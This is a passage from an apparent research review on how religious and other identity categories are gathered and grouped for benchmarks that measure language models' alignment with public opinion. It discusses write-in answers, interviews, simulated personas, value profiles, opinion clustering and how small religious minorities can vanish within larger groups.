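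Merged categories still limit which differences an audit can detect. Huang and Lee found no difference in the models' errors by religion after holding other traits equal, but their only categories were Protestant, Catholic, other religion and no religion.

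## Asking people to describe themselves

A pollster who lets people write their own answers doesn't have to decide in advance which identities to list. But someone still has to sort those answers into groups before a benchmark can use them, and may put people in the wrong group then.

### PRISM's write-in answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their replies, often on controversial subjects. PRISM records which replies people like, not how they answer survey questions, so it is not an opinion-alignment benchmark. Unusually, participants typed their own answers to "What is your religious affiliation?" and to a similar question about ethnicity, or chose "Prefer not to say". The researchers asked it this way because they saw no obvious list of options that would suit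 so many countries.

Participants gave 137 different answers about religion and 264 about ethnicity. The answers about religion averaged 12 characters, the length of "Christianity", so most people evidently wrote a label rather than an explanation.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo sorted the answers into categories, and two of the researchers then checked its work. It had made some bad mistakes, such as classifying people as White when they gave their ethnicity as "American". The researchers first judged each answer separately. They agreed on 96% of the religion answers, which left five to discuss, and on 94% of the ethnicity answers. This shows that they applied much the same rules, but not that participants would have accepted the results. Both were also checking the same machine labels, which may have raised their agreement.

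For unclear answers such as "American", the researchers used the ethnicity the person had given Prolific, the recruitment platform. If Prolific had none, they recorded "Prefer not to say". A person who had answered the question could therefore appear in the data as having declined to answer.

The researchers generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, whether the person believed in it or only belonged to it. Someone who wrote "culturally Jewish, but an atheist" would count as Jewish. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it discards the kind of detail a write-in answer can provide.

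The table shows the resulting categories, along with the number of people who returned for a second study two years later.

| Category | PRISM, 2023 | Returned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 762 | 270 |
| Christian | 487 | 190 |
| Agnostic | 71 | 20 |
| Prefer not to say | 59 | 18 |
| Jewish | 42 | 9 |
| Muslim | 31 | 8 |
| Spiritual | 18 | 5 |
| Buddhist | 12 | 3 |
| Folk religion | 6 | 3 |
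| Hindu | 5 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |
| Sikh | 3 | 2 |

PRISM's open question produced twelve categories, the same number as OpinionQA's closed one, and PRISM's are in some ways cruder. PRISM has one category for Christians, whereas OpinionQA has four. A simplified version of PRISM's data has only six categories. Its "No Affiliation" group has 851 people, exactly as many as the non-religious, agnostic and "spiritual" participants combined. Hindus and Sikhs are apparently in an "Other" group of 30.

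Write-in answers also don't make small groups larger. Only the non-religious and Christian categories would meet SimBench's minimum of 300 people, and in the second study no category would.

The main advantage of PRISM's approach is that the researchers published the original answers. Anyone who dislikes their categories can sort the answers again, for example by separating people who wrote "Catholic" from those who wrote only "Christian". OpinionQA's users can't do this because its respondents chose from a list.

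### What PRISM-X adds

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was the second study. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants compared four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One version was unmodified, and another had a prompt describing the participant. The researchers had trained the other two on PRISM's ratings. One was trained on everyone's ratings together, and the other was trained to adapt to each participant's own ratings as well.

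The descriptions did not help. Participants preferred the first reply from the version with the description in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the unmodified version. Much of the difference was due to length, since the version with the description gave shorter replies and people tended to prefer longer ones. Descriptions limited to demographic facts earned an average rating of 52 out of 100. Adding a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's own statements, conversations and ratings raised this to 59. The person's own words may have contributed to the improvement, but their effect can't be separated from that of the ratings. The study also used fairly small models, and a stronger one might make better use of a description.

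Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, based on their demographics and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave. After reading the participant's real conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote the participant's side of the conversation, it often repeated details from the description word for word. On a ten-point scale measuring this repetition, GPT-4o scored 3.62 and the real participants scored 1.36. A model can evidently turn a self-description into a caricature, much as it does with an identity label.

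The participants preferred to be asked. They rated the acceptability of methods that learn from what users say they want or like at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

### Finding themes in longer answers

PRISM's short answers were fairly easy to sort. Longer answers contain more information, but coding thousands of them by hand takes a lot of work. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) presents a way to automate much of it. The researchers asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in at least two or three sentences each. The questions suggested topics, such as family traditions and languages for race, because without suggestions some people in pilot tests had written only one word. The median answer about race was 31 words long.

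The method has five steps, which the researchers carried out separately for race, gender and sexual orientation:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, but no single number has a clear meaning.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each list from only 32 numbers, at most four of which can be above zero for any answer. This limit pushes the network to use each number for one recurring subject.
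3. For each of the 32 numbers, GPT-4o compares ten answers that score highly on it with ten that score zero, and describes what only the first ten have in common. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates high-scoring answers from the rest. One of the resulting themes is "mentions cultural food as important to identity".
4. The researchers remove descriptions that work poorly or that concern only writing style. This left 26 themes for race, 27 for gender and 28 for sexual orientation.
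5. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads every answer and marks each theme as present or absent.

An answer can contain any number of themes. One participant wrote about being Mexican-American, growing up around Spanish speakers without learning the language, and eating Mexican and American food. The method found five themes in this answer, including ancestry, language and food, whereas a closed question might have recorded only "Hispanic".

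Participants also answered multiple-choice questions about the same identities. Afterwards, 67% said their written answer gave important information about their race that the multiple-choice question had missed, and 61% said the same for gender and 63% for sexual orientation. These shares would probably be lower in the general population, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people from minorities, who were more likely to say this. The odds of saying so were twice as high for racial minorities as for White people, and five times as high for gender minorities as for cisgender men and women (those whose gender matches their sex at birth).

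The standard categories explained little of the variation in which themes people mentioned. The median share explained (R-squared) was 0.15 for race, 0.12 for gender and 0.22 for sexual orientation. A few themes followed the categories closely, such as being Black or African American, which had an R-squared of 0.77.

These low figures are good evidence that written answers contain information the categories don't, but they don't show how much people within a category differ. A theme records what someone chose to mention. Two Korean Americans may eat the same food every day, but only one may think to write about it. Errors in marking the themes also lower R-squared.

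### How reliable the themes are

To check the marking, Wang and colleagues had a trained researcher mark 100 answers by hand for each of 24 of the themes. They measured agreement between the two sets of marks using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.65. Agreement was highest for race (0.77), followed by sexual orientation (0.67) and gender (0.54).

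The lowest kappa, 0.54, is a problem for anyone who wants to form groups from the themes. The model and the researcher each marked a theme as present about 13% of the time. At that rate, a kappa of 0.54 means the model finds only about 60% of the answers in which the researcher saw the theme, and wrongly adds about as many as it misses. The estimated size of the group would be right, but about four in ten of its members would not belong in it. With a kappa of 0.77, about two in ten would not belong.

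The method can also miss subjects. A manual check of 100 answers about race found that 5% mentioned discrimination and 5% mentioned racial privilege, but neither was among the themes. The autoencoder is limited to 32 numbers, so it keeps the most common subjects and drops the rest or merges them into other themes. Doubling the limit to 64 recovered many of the missing subjects but also produced more near-duplicates. The method can therefore leave out small groups, as a pollster can when shortening a list of religions.

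The study didn't test whether the themes help to explain people's opinions, which is the most important question for a benchmark. It did find that the themes help to explain differences in health. For example, people who wrote about not fully belonging to their racial group reported worse mental and physical health than others in the same category. The study also provides no evidence about how people describe their religion in their own words, because its questions about religion were all multiple-choice.

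### Closed questions that allow more than one label

A survey can also record more detail without collecting essays, most simply by accepting several answers to a question. When Wang and colleagues let people tick every answer that applied, they received about 122 answers per 100 people for race and about 132 for sexual orientation. A religion question in this form would let someone who practises both Buddhism and Shinto report both. Pew's current rules would place that person under "Other" for naming two religions.

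Surveys can also mix formats. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, used a list for education, a text box for ethnicity, and a list with a "Prefer to self-describe" option for gender. PRISM had a similar option for gender, but only three of its 1,500 participants used it, one of them to complain about the question and say he was male. Such an option is easy to add, but few people may use it.

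Separate questions about belonging, belief and practice would help with religion in particular. A weekly churchgoer and a woman who calls herself Catholic because of her Italian grandparents would both say they belong, but only the churchgoer would say she practises. A man who believes in God but dislikes churches could report his belief without claiming a religion. Pew's question about being Catholic "aside from religion" already separates one kind of belonging. The drawback is that three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, so twelve religions would produce 96 groups, most of them tiny.

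Pollsters could also ask people how much an identity matters to them. Wang and colleagues did this with a five-point scale from "Not at all important" to "Extremely important". A benchmark could then check whether a model's answers match only those of the people who care most about their religion, which might happen if the model had learned mainly from what those people write.

An option such as "None of these describes me" would count the people who reject the question's categories, who in current surveys are scattered among "No religion", "Other" and refusals. A Sikh can choose "Other", and an atheist "No religion", without objecting to the categories. The new option would not show what the people who chose it would have preferred, so it should probably come with a text box.

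Asking again later would identify people whose answers change. Wang and colleagues suggest asking about past as well as current identity, because many of their participants described their identity as fluid or uncertain. In PRISM-X, participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and could edit it. Although 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their views, 46.8% made changes, most of them small. Showing people their earlier answer about religion might reduce accidental switching between labels, but it could also discourage them from reporting a real change.

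### Degree of religiosity in place of a label

For some purposes, knowing how religious people are may be more useful than knowing which religion they name. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models mention religion when people ask for everyday ethical advice, for example about forgiveness or a failing marriage. They asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religious ideas, practices or leaders to come up in an answer. Each person rated ten questions from a pool of 343, on a scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes".

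More religious people expected more references to religion, while people who were not religious still gave moderate ratings on average. Grouping raters by religiosity instead of religion also puts more ratings in each group. Each question received only about 33 ratings, and the raters belonged to 14 religious categories. Catholics, the largest category, would supply about seven ratings per question, and a category making up 1% of the sample would usually supply none. Three equal-sized groups based on religiosity would supply about eleven each.

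The 27 models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mentioned religion in only about 8% of their answers. This figure exaggerates the general gap between models and people, because Wingate and colleagues built the final benchmark from the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch. The benchmark compares what people expect with what models do. It scores models against the average of all raters, so scoring them separately for each level of religiosity would be a further step.

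Religiosity can't replace affiliation entirely. A devout Baptist and a devout Muslim may both want religious advice, but one may want to hear about a pastor and the other about an imam. A scale that groups them together hides this difference, as a broad label would. Such a scale seems best suited to questions on which religious people of different faiths tend to agree.

### Membership weights

Benchmarks currently treat membership of a group as all or nothing. To use richer answers, they could give each person a membership weight for each group, from 0 (not a member) to 1 (a full member). Extending OpinionQA's formula, the opinion distribution of group g on question q would be

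D(g, q) = Σ w(h) · m(h, g) · F(h, q) / Σ w(h) · m(h, g)

As before, w(h) is person h's survey weight and F(h, q) marks the answer they chose. The new term, m(h, g), is how fully that person belongs to group g. If every m is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as OpinionQA's.

The following example uses three invented people with equal survey weights. Each person answers three yes-or-no questions, about belonging, belief and practice, and their Catholic weight is the share they answer yes to. The rest of their weight goes to "no religion".

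| | Belongs | Believes | Practises | Catholic weight | No-religion weight | Supports a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No | 1/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | No | 1/3 | 2/3 | No |

In a forced-choice survey, Ana and Ben would say "Catholic" and Carla "no religion", so support would be 50% among Catholics and 0% among people with no religion. With membership weights, the Catholic group has a total weight of 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/3. Ben, the only supporter, has a weight of 1/3 in that group, so support is (1/3) / (5/3) = 20%. The no-religion group has a total weight of 4/3, half of it from Ben, so support there is 50%.

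Now suppose that a model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. Its alignment scores depend on how the researchers set the weights:

| Rule for membership | Support among Catholics | Model's score | Support with no religion | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 50% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Three questions count equally | 20% | 0.70 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Belonging counts half, the others a quarter each | 29% | 0.79 | 40% | 0.90 |

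The model seems to represent Catholics better under the first rule and people with no religion better under the other two, although nobody's opinion has changed. With thousands of respondents, the scores would differ much less between rules, because most people in the larger religions would have weights near 0 or 1. The example still shows the method's main weakness, which is that researchers have to choose the weights and no choice is obviously correct. They should choose the rule before they see any scores and report how much the results change under other reasonable rules. Alternatively, respondents could set their own weights, for example by dividing 100 points among the groups they feel part of.

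Researchers must also decide whether a person's weights must add up to 1. If they do, someone who is fully both Buddhist and Shinto counts as half a member of each group. This makes the group sizes add up to the total population, but it understates the person's ties to both religions. An alignment score describes one group at a time, so giving the person full weight in each group seems more sensible.

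Partial members also tend to make groups look alike, because the same person's opinions count in several of them. To address this, benchmark designers could publish a second score for full members only. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the model represents full members much better or worse than partial members.

### Costs

Coding errors do the most damage in small groups. One mistake would change PRISM's group of Sikhs by a third, but would hardly affect its 487 Christians. Membership weights can make a group slightly larger by counting partial members. A weighted group's effective size is usually estimated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, so fifty full members and fifty half-members have an effective size of 90. Weights don't enlarge a religion that has three full members and no partial ones.

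Detailed answers can also identify people. PRISM's researchers used software to search for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 passages by participants, which the researchers checked by hand and found to contain no personal details. Such software can't detect a revealing combination of ordinary facts, however. More than 20 countries had only one participant born there, and the public data include each person's country of birth, age band, and own description of their religion and ethnicity, so an acquaintance might well recognise someone. PRISM's terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, but this offers little protection to a person who would be in danger if others learned their religion. Wang and colleagues share their data only on request, which is safer but makes their work harder to check.

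Free text is also harder to use across languages. PRISM required participants to be fluent in English, and about 98% of what they wrote was in English. A survey in twenty languages would need coders who understand the religious terms in each. A text box also wouldn't help much in Japan, where people who visit shrines may still write "none" when asked about their *shūkyō* (religion).

A new question would also make results harder to compare with earlier surveys. Pollsters can limit this problem by asking the old question too. Wang and colleagues did this by following each written description with standard options. Researchers can then see which descriptions go with which label and calculate scores using either one. Writing three sentences about their background might change which boxes a person then ticks. A survey could test this by giving half of its respondents the boxes first.

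## Forming groups from interviews, values and opinions

Researchers can also describe people by what they said in an interview, how they answered other questions or how they voted on a list of statements. Such descriptions often predict a person's answers better than demographic labels. They are less useful for checking how a model treats a religious minority, because researchers must either add the labels back or risk missing the minority in the data.

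### Two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, and followed up on their answers. The average transcript has about 6,500 words. Participants then took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart.

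The researchers gave a model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the 2026 revision) one kind of information about each participant and had it predict that person's survey answers. They removed the answers it had to predict from that information. The last column of the table shows the difference in accuracy between the ideological groups that the model predicted best and worst.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Gap between ideological groups |
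|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 7.9 points |
| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 points |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 points |
| For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 5.2 points |

Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the demographic labels added only about one point. An open model trained on other participants' answers did only slightly better with demographics, at 62.2%, but reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers.

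A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better than demographics (59.7%), so a brief self-description may give a model little more information than a demographic label. But a two-hour interview is probably longer than necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview.

Combining interviews with survey answers also improved the distributions that an alignment score would use. The average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers fell from 0.31 to 0.16 answer steps. The simulations also exaggerated the link between attitudes and political ideology less, as the average correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.38, closer to the 0.26 among real people.

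The effect on gaps between groups was mixed. Survey answers narrowed the ideological gap, but the interview alone made no significant difference to it. The gap between racial groups widened from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with interviews. Since average accuracy rose by nine points, every racial group probably gained, but some gained less than others. The combined information also widened the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often, from 2.7 points to 3.9. That change is small and could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that richer information helps religious and non-religious people equally.

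This design scores predictions about individuals, so a researcher who wants a score for Catholics still has to ask who is Catholic. A sample of 1,052 Americans would include only about ten Muslims. Keeping the interviews private protects participants but prevents other researchers from regrouping participants by what they said. Three of the study's authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

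### Life stories written by a model

Interviews are expensive, so *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) uses life stories invented by language models. The stories are about 10,000 replies to the prompt "Tell me about yourself" from models that had only been pretrained on text. One is narrated by someone in their 60s who grew up poor in the backwoods.

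A story may not mention the narrator's race or education, so the researchers had the model answer a pollster's demographic questions as the narrator. They repeated the questions several times per story to estimate the probability of each trait. Suppose a narrator has a 0.9 probability of being a woman, 0.8 of being over 65 and 0.5 of being a graduate. The story's match with a respondent who is a female graduate over 65 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. In the version that usually came closest to the real distributions of answers, the researchers gave each Pew respondent the best-matching story and added the respondent's real demographic traits to it. The model then answered Pew's questions as that person.

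On a survey about food and medicine, Llama 3 70B's answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.227 from the real answers when the model was given life stories matched to people's demographic labels. The distance was 0.238 with a list of demographic questions and answers, and 0.254 with a short biography. Randomly assigned life stories gave 0.270, which is worse than using no story, so the stories helped only when they fitted the person's labels. Two random halves of the real respondents were only 0.057 apart.

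Moon and colleagues write that their method consistently beats the simpler prompts, but in their own results with the model Mixtral 8x22B, the short biography came closest to the real answers on one of the three surveys.

The stories also worked less well for minorities. The distance was 0.233 for White respondents and 0.311 for everyone else, whom the researchers merged into one group. That group's smaller sample explains part of the difference. Moon and colleagues also point out that there are fewer stories to choose from for minorities, which leads to poorer matches.

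*Anamnesis* (2026), a software platform based on this method, generates longer stories from the same interview questions that Park and colleagues used. It still labels each story by having a model answer a multiple-choice demographic question for the invented person, so the categories again come from a fixed list.

### Survey answers and shopping histories

Lee and colleagues compared their character sketches with the simplest demographic prompt, a single label such as "You are male". They measured the total variation distance between the answers each prompt produced and real groups' answers in the General Social Survey. The single label came closer to the real answers (0.151) than sketches based on shopping records (0.163) or film reviews (0.169).

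One reason is that the model had to infer people's traits before the researchers could assign the sketches to groups. The researchers could check these inferences for the sketches based on survey answers. In those, the model inferred religion correctly only 31% to 40% of the time, depending on the survey, so a sketch of an agnostic could easily be grouped with Protestants.

Lee and colleagues also wrote sketches from 80% of a person's General Social Survey answers and predicted the group's answers to the remaining questions. Averaged over three random splits of the questions, the distances were:

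| What the model received | Distance |
|---|---|
| A single label | 0.149 |
| A sketch from survey answers | 0.163 |
| A sketch from survey answers and the person's real demographics | 0.134 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer evidence in people's answers. But the answers helped only when the model also had the person's real demographics, probably because the sketches then went to the right groups. Park and colleagues got better results with survey answers, which doesn't contradict this finding, since they predicted individuals and didn't need to sort them into groups first.

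### Differences added at random

Real people who share a party label disagree with each other more than simulated people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* describes a way to add this disagreement without using anyone's individual answers. Each simulated person gets a level of interest in politics and a priority for each of six values, such as tradition and security. Many also get issues on which they are more liberal or more conservative than most people who share their politics. The researchers draw all of these at random. They give more of these issues to simulated people who follow politics less, because political scientists have found that consistent ideologies are mostly limited to people who follow politics closely.

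The main score is an error that measures how far the correlations between simulated people's opinions differ from those in real people. For every pair of questions, the researchers take the difference between the simulated and real correlations, then square these differences, add them up and take the square root. A model can lower this error by answering partly at random, which weakens all correlations. The researchers therefore compare methods at the same reliability, meaning how consistently a simulated person answers when asked the same question twice.

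The researchers adjusted Qwen3.8-27B's reliability to be close to that of real people and tested it on 14 questions about subjects such as climate and taxes. Its error was 2.51 with ordinary demographic prompts and 1.65 with the added differences. The best of the other methods, which included life stories, had an error of 2.15, and two samples of real people differed by 1.10. Adding the differences also gave the lowest error on two further surveys and with a second open model. Results were mixed with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose reliability the researchers could not adjust in the same way.

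The method keeps demographic labels in the prompt, including party, race and ideology. For these results, the researchers also adjusted the answers to match real totals for each party. The traits do not include religion, but a similar design could give simulated Catholics different levels of belief and practice, so that a model would not treat them all as devout. This study did not test that.

### Value profiles

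Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, formed groups without demographic labels. A language model reads some of a person's answers and describes values that could explain them, such as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade". A second model learns to predict the person's other answers from this description.

The researchers measure how informative a description is by how much it reduces the model's average prediction error. The error for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer. If a description raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.5, the error falls by log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. On the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the answers they summarised. They were more informative than demographics on four of the five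 datasets that included demographics. The exception was a survey from OpinionQA, where political affiliation is a strong predictor of people's answers.

An algorithm forms groups by picking a few profiles, for example four, from a set of 100. It looks for the combination that gives the lowest total error when each person is assigned to the profile that best predicts their answers. It assigns new people to groups using some of their answers, and the researchers test the predictions on other answers from the same people. On the OpinionQA survey, four groups predicted answers better than political ideology, the best single demographic label. The comparison slightly favours the profiles, because the algorithm uses several of a person's answers to the same survey, while ideology is a single answer.

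Sorensen and colleagues then compared the groups with the labels they had set aside. When the algorithm split respondents to the OpinionQA survey into two groups, one was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal, so the groups reproduced a familiar label. In a dataset where 160 people judged the toxicity of chatbot conversations, however, every demographic category was spread almost evenly across the groups. Those groups differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated.

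Groups based on values therefore seem most useful where demographics explain little. They can also misrepresent the people in them, because a model infers each person's value profile from their answers, and several profiles could explain the same answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own.

### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, an online discussion platform, groups people by their votes on short statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used it to ask 1,002 Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, 275 remained, and the average participant voted on about 34.

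Polis first uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most. This turns each person into a point on a map, where people who voted alike are close together. A method called k-means then divides the map. It places a few centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle. The result was two groups, with 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, although the paper gives the number of participants as 1,002.)

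The researchers used the groups to choose principles for training a model. They ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of each group g that agree with it:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59 and fails, even though about 85% of all participants support it. The formula is meant to stop a majority from overruling a smaller group.

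When Huang and colleagues tested the resulting model on OpinionQA, it scored 2 to 3 points lower for every political group than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. They think this is because the new model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with participants' wish for impartiality. People can evidently want a chatbot to behave in a way that lowers its alignment score with them.

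### Scoring the range of views

Some newer benchmarks measure whether a single answer represents different views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced OvertonBench in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, naming it after the "Overton window", the range of views acceptable in public debate. They recruited 1,208 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own view.

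The researchers cluster people into opinion groups for each question, using a method adapted from Polis. They choose the number of groups based on how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one. An answer covers a group if the group's average rating of it is above 4, and the score is the share of groups covered. If three groups give an answer average ratings of 4.3, 4.1 and 2.5, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. The models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41.

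The measure counts every group equally, whether it has 20 members or 600. This is an advantage over a population average, which 20 people hardly affect. But *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which applies the measure to simulated lawmakers, warns that longer texts can score higher just by addressing more groups.

An automated version replaces the human raters with a model that predicts their ratings, and its ranking of models has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. The result may still depend on what "represent" means. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changes the instructions so that an answer gets credit for including a person's view among others, even if it doesn't agree with that person throughout. An answer on abortion that lists the Church's position among five others would do well under these instructions,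 though a devout Catholic might give it a low rating.

PluralEval, described in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, does not group people. It breaks their free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when users revealed what they believed. A list of missing claims is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show whether they come mostly from people of one religion.

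That question is still open for coverage benchmarks in general. Wu and Bodhwani identified four studies of coverage published by October 2026, all of which judged it against a whole population rather than a subgroup such as members of one religion.

### What happens to a small minority

Opinion groups depend on which statements people vote on, and someone has to choose those statements, just as a pollster has to choose the list of religions. If every statement is about taxes and trade, Muslims will be spread across the economic groups, and the results won't show what they have in common. Adding a few statements about prayer at work might put them in one group, but it might also separate the devout from everyone else.

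Even a good choice of statements doesn't guarantee that a small minority gets its own group. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people belong to a religious minority. Giving them their own group would reduce the total prediction error by 10, or 1 per person. Splitting 500 other people into two slightly different groups would reduce it by 15, or 0.03 per person. The algorithm of Sorensen and colleagues minimises total error, so it would split the 500 and leave the ten in a group that describes them badly. K-means has the same weakness, because it minimises the total squared distance between people and their group's centre.

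Once a minority is inside a larger group, group-aware consensus no longer protects it. Suppose ten of the 708 people in the larger Polis group belong to one religion and all reject a statement, while 95% of the others in the group agree. The group's overall agreement is still 94%. If 90% of the smaller group also agree, the statement scores 0.84 and easily passes. If the ten had been a group of their own, the statement would have scored 0. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is fair from these ten people's point of view, even though Huang and colleagues chose the formula to prevent majority rule.

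Grouping people by opinion would also tend to lower OpinionQA scores, because scores rise when a group mixes people who disagree, and clustering separates those people. Researchers should form the groups from one set of questions and score models on another. Otherwise, chance differences in people's answers will make the groups look more distinct than they are.

Recording identity labels alongside the other answers would solve part of the problem, because researchers could see which groups the members of a religion ended up in and whether they fare worse there. Huang and colleagues couldn't do this for race because the company that recruited their participants didn't track it. Sorensen and colleagues, whose method often predicts people better than labels do, still recommend collecting demographic data to check for unfair differences. Park and colleagues could find the wider gap between racial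 groups only because they knew participants' race.
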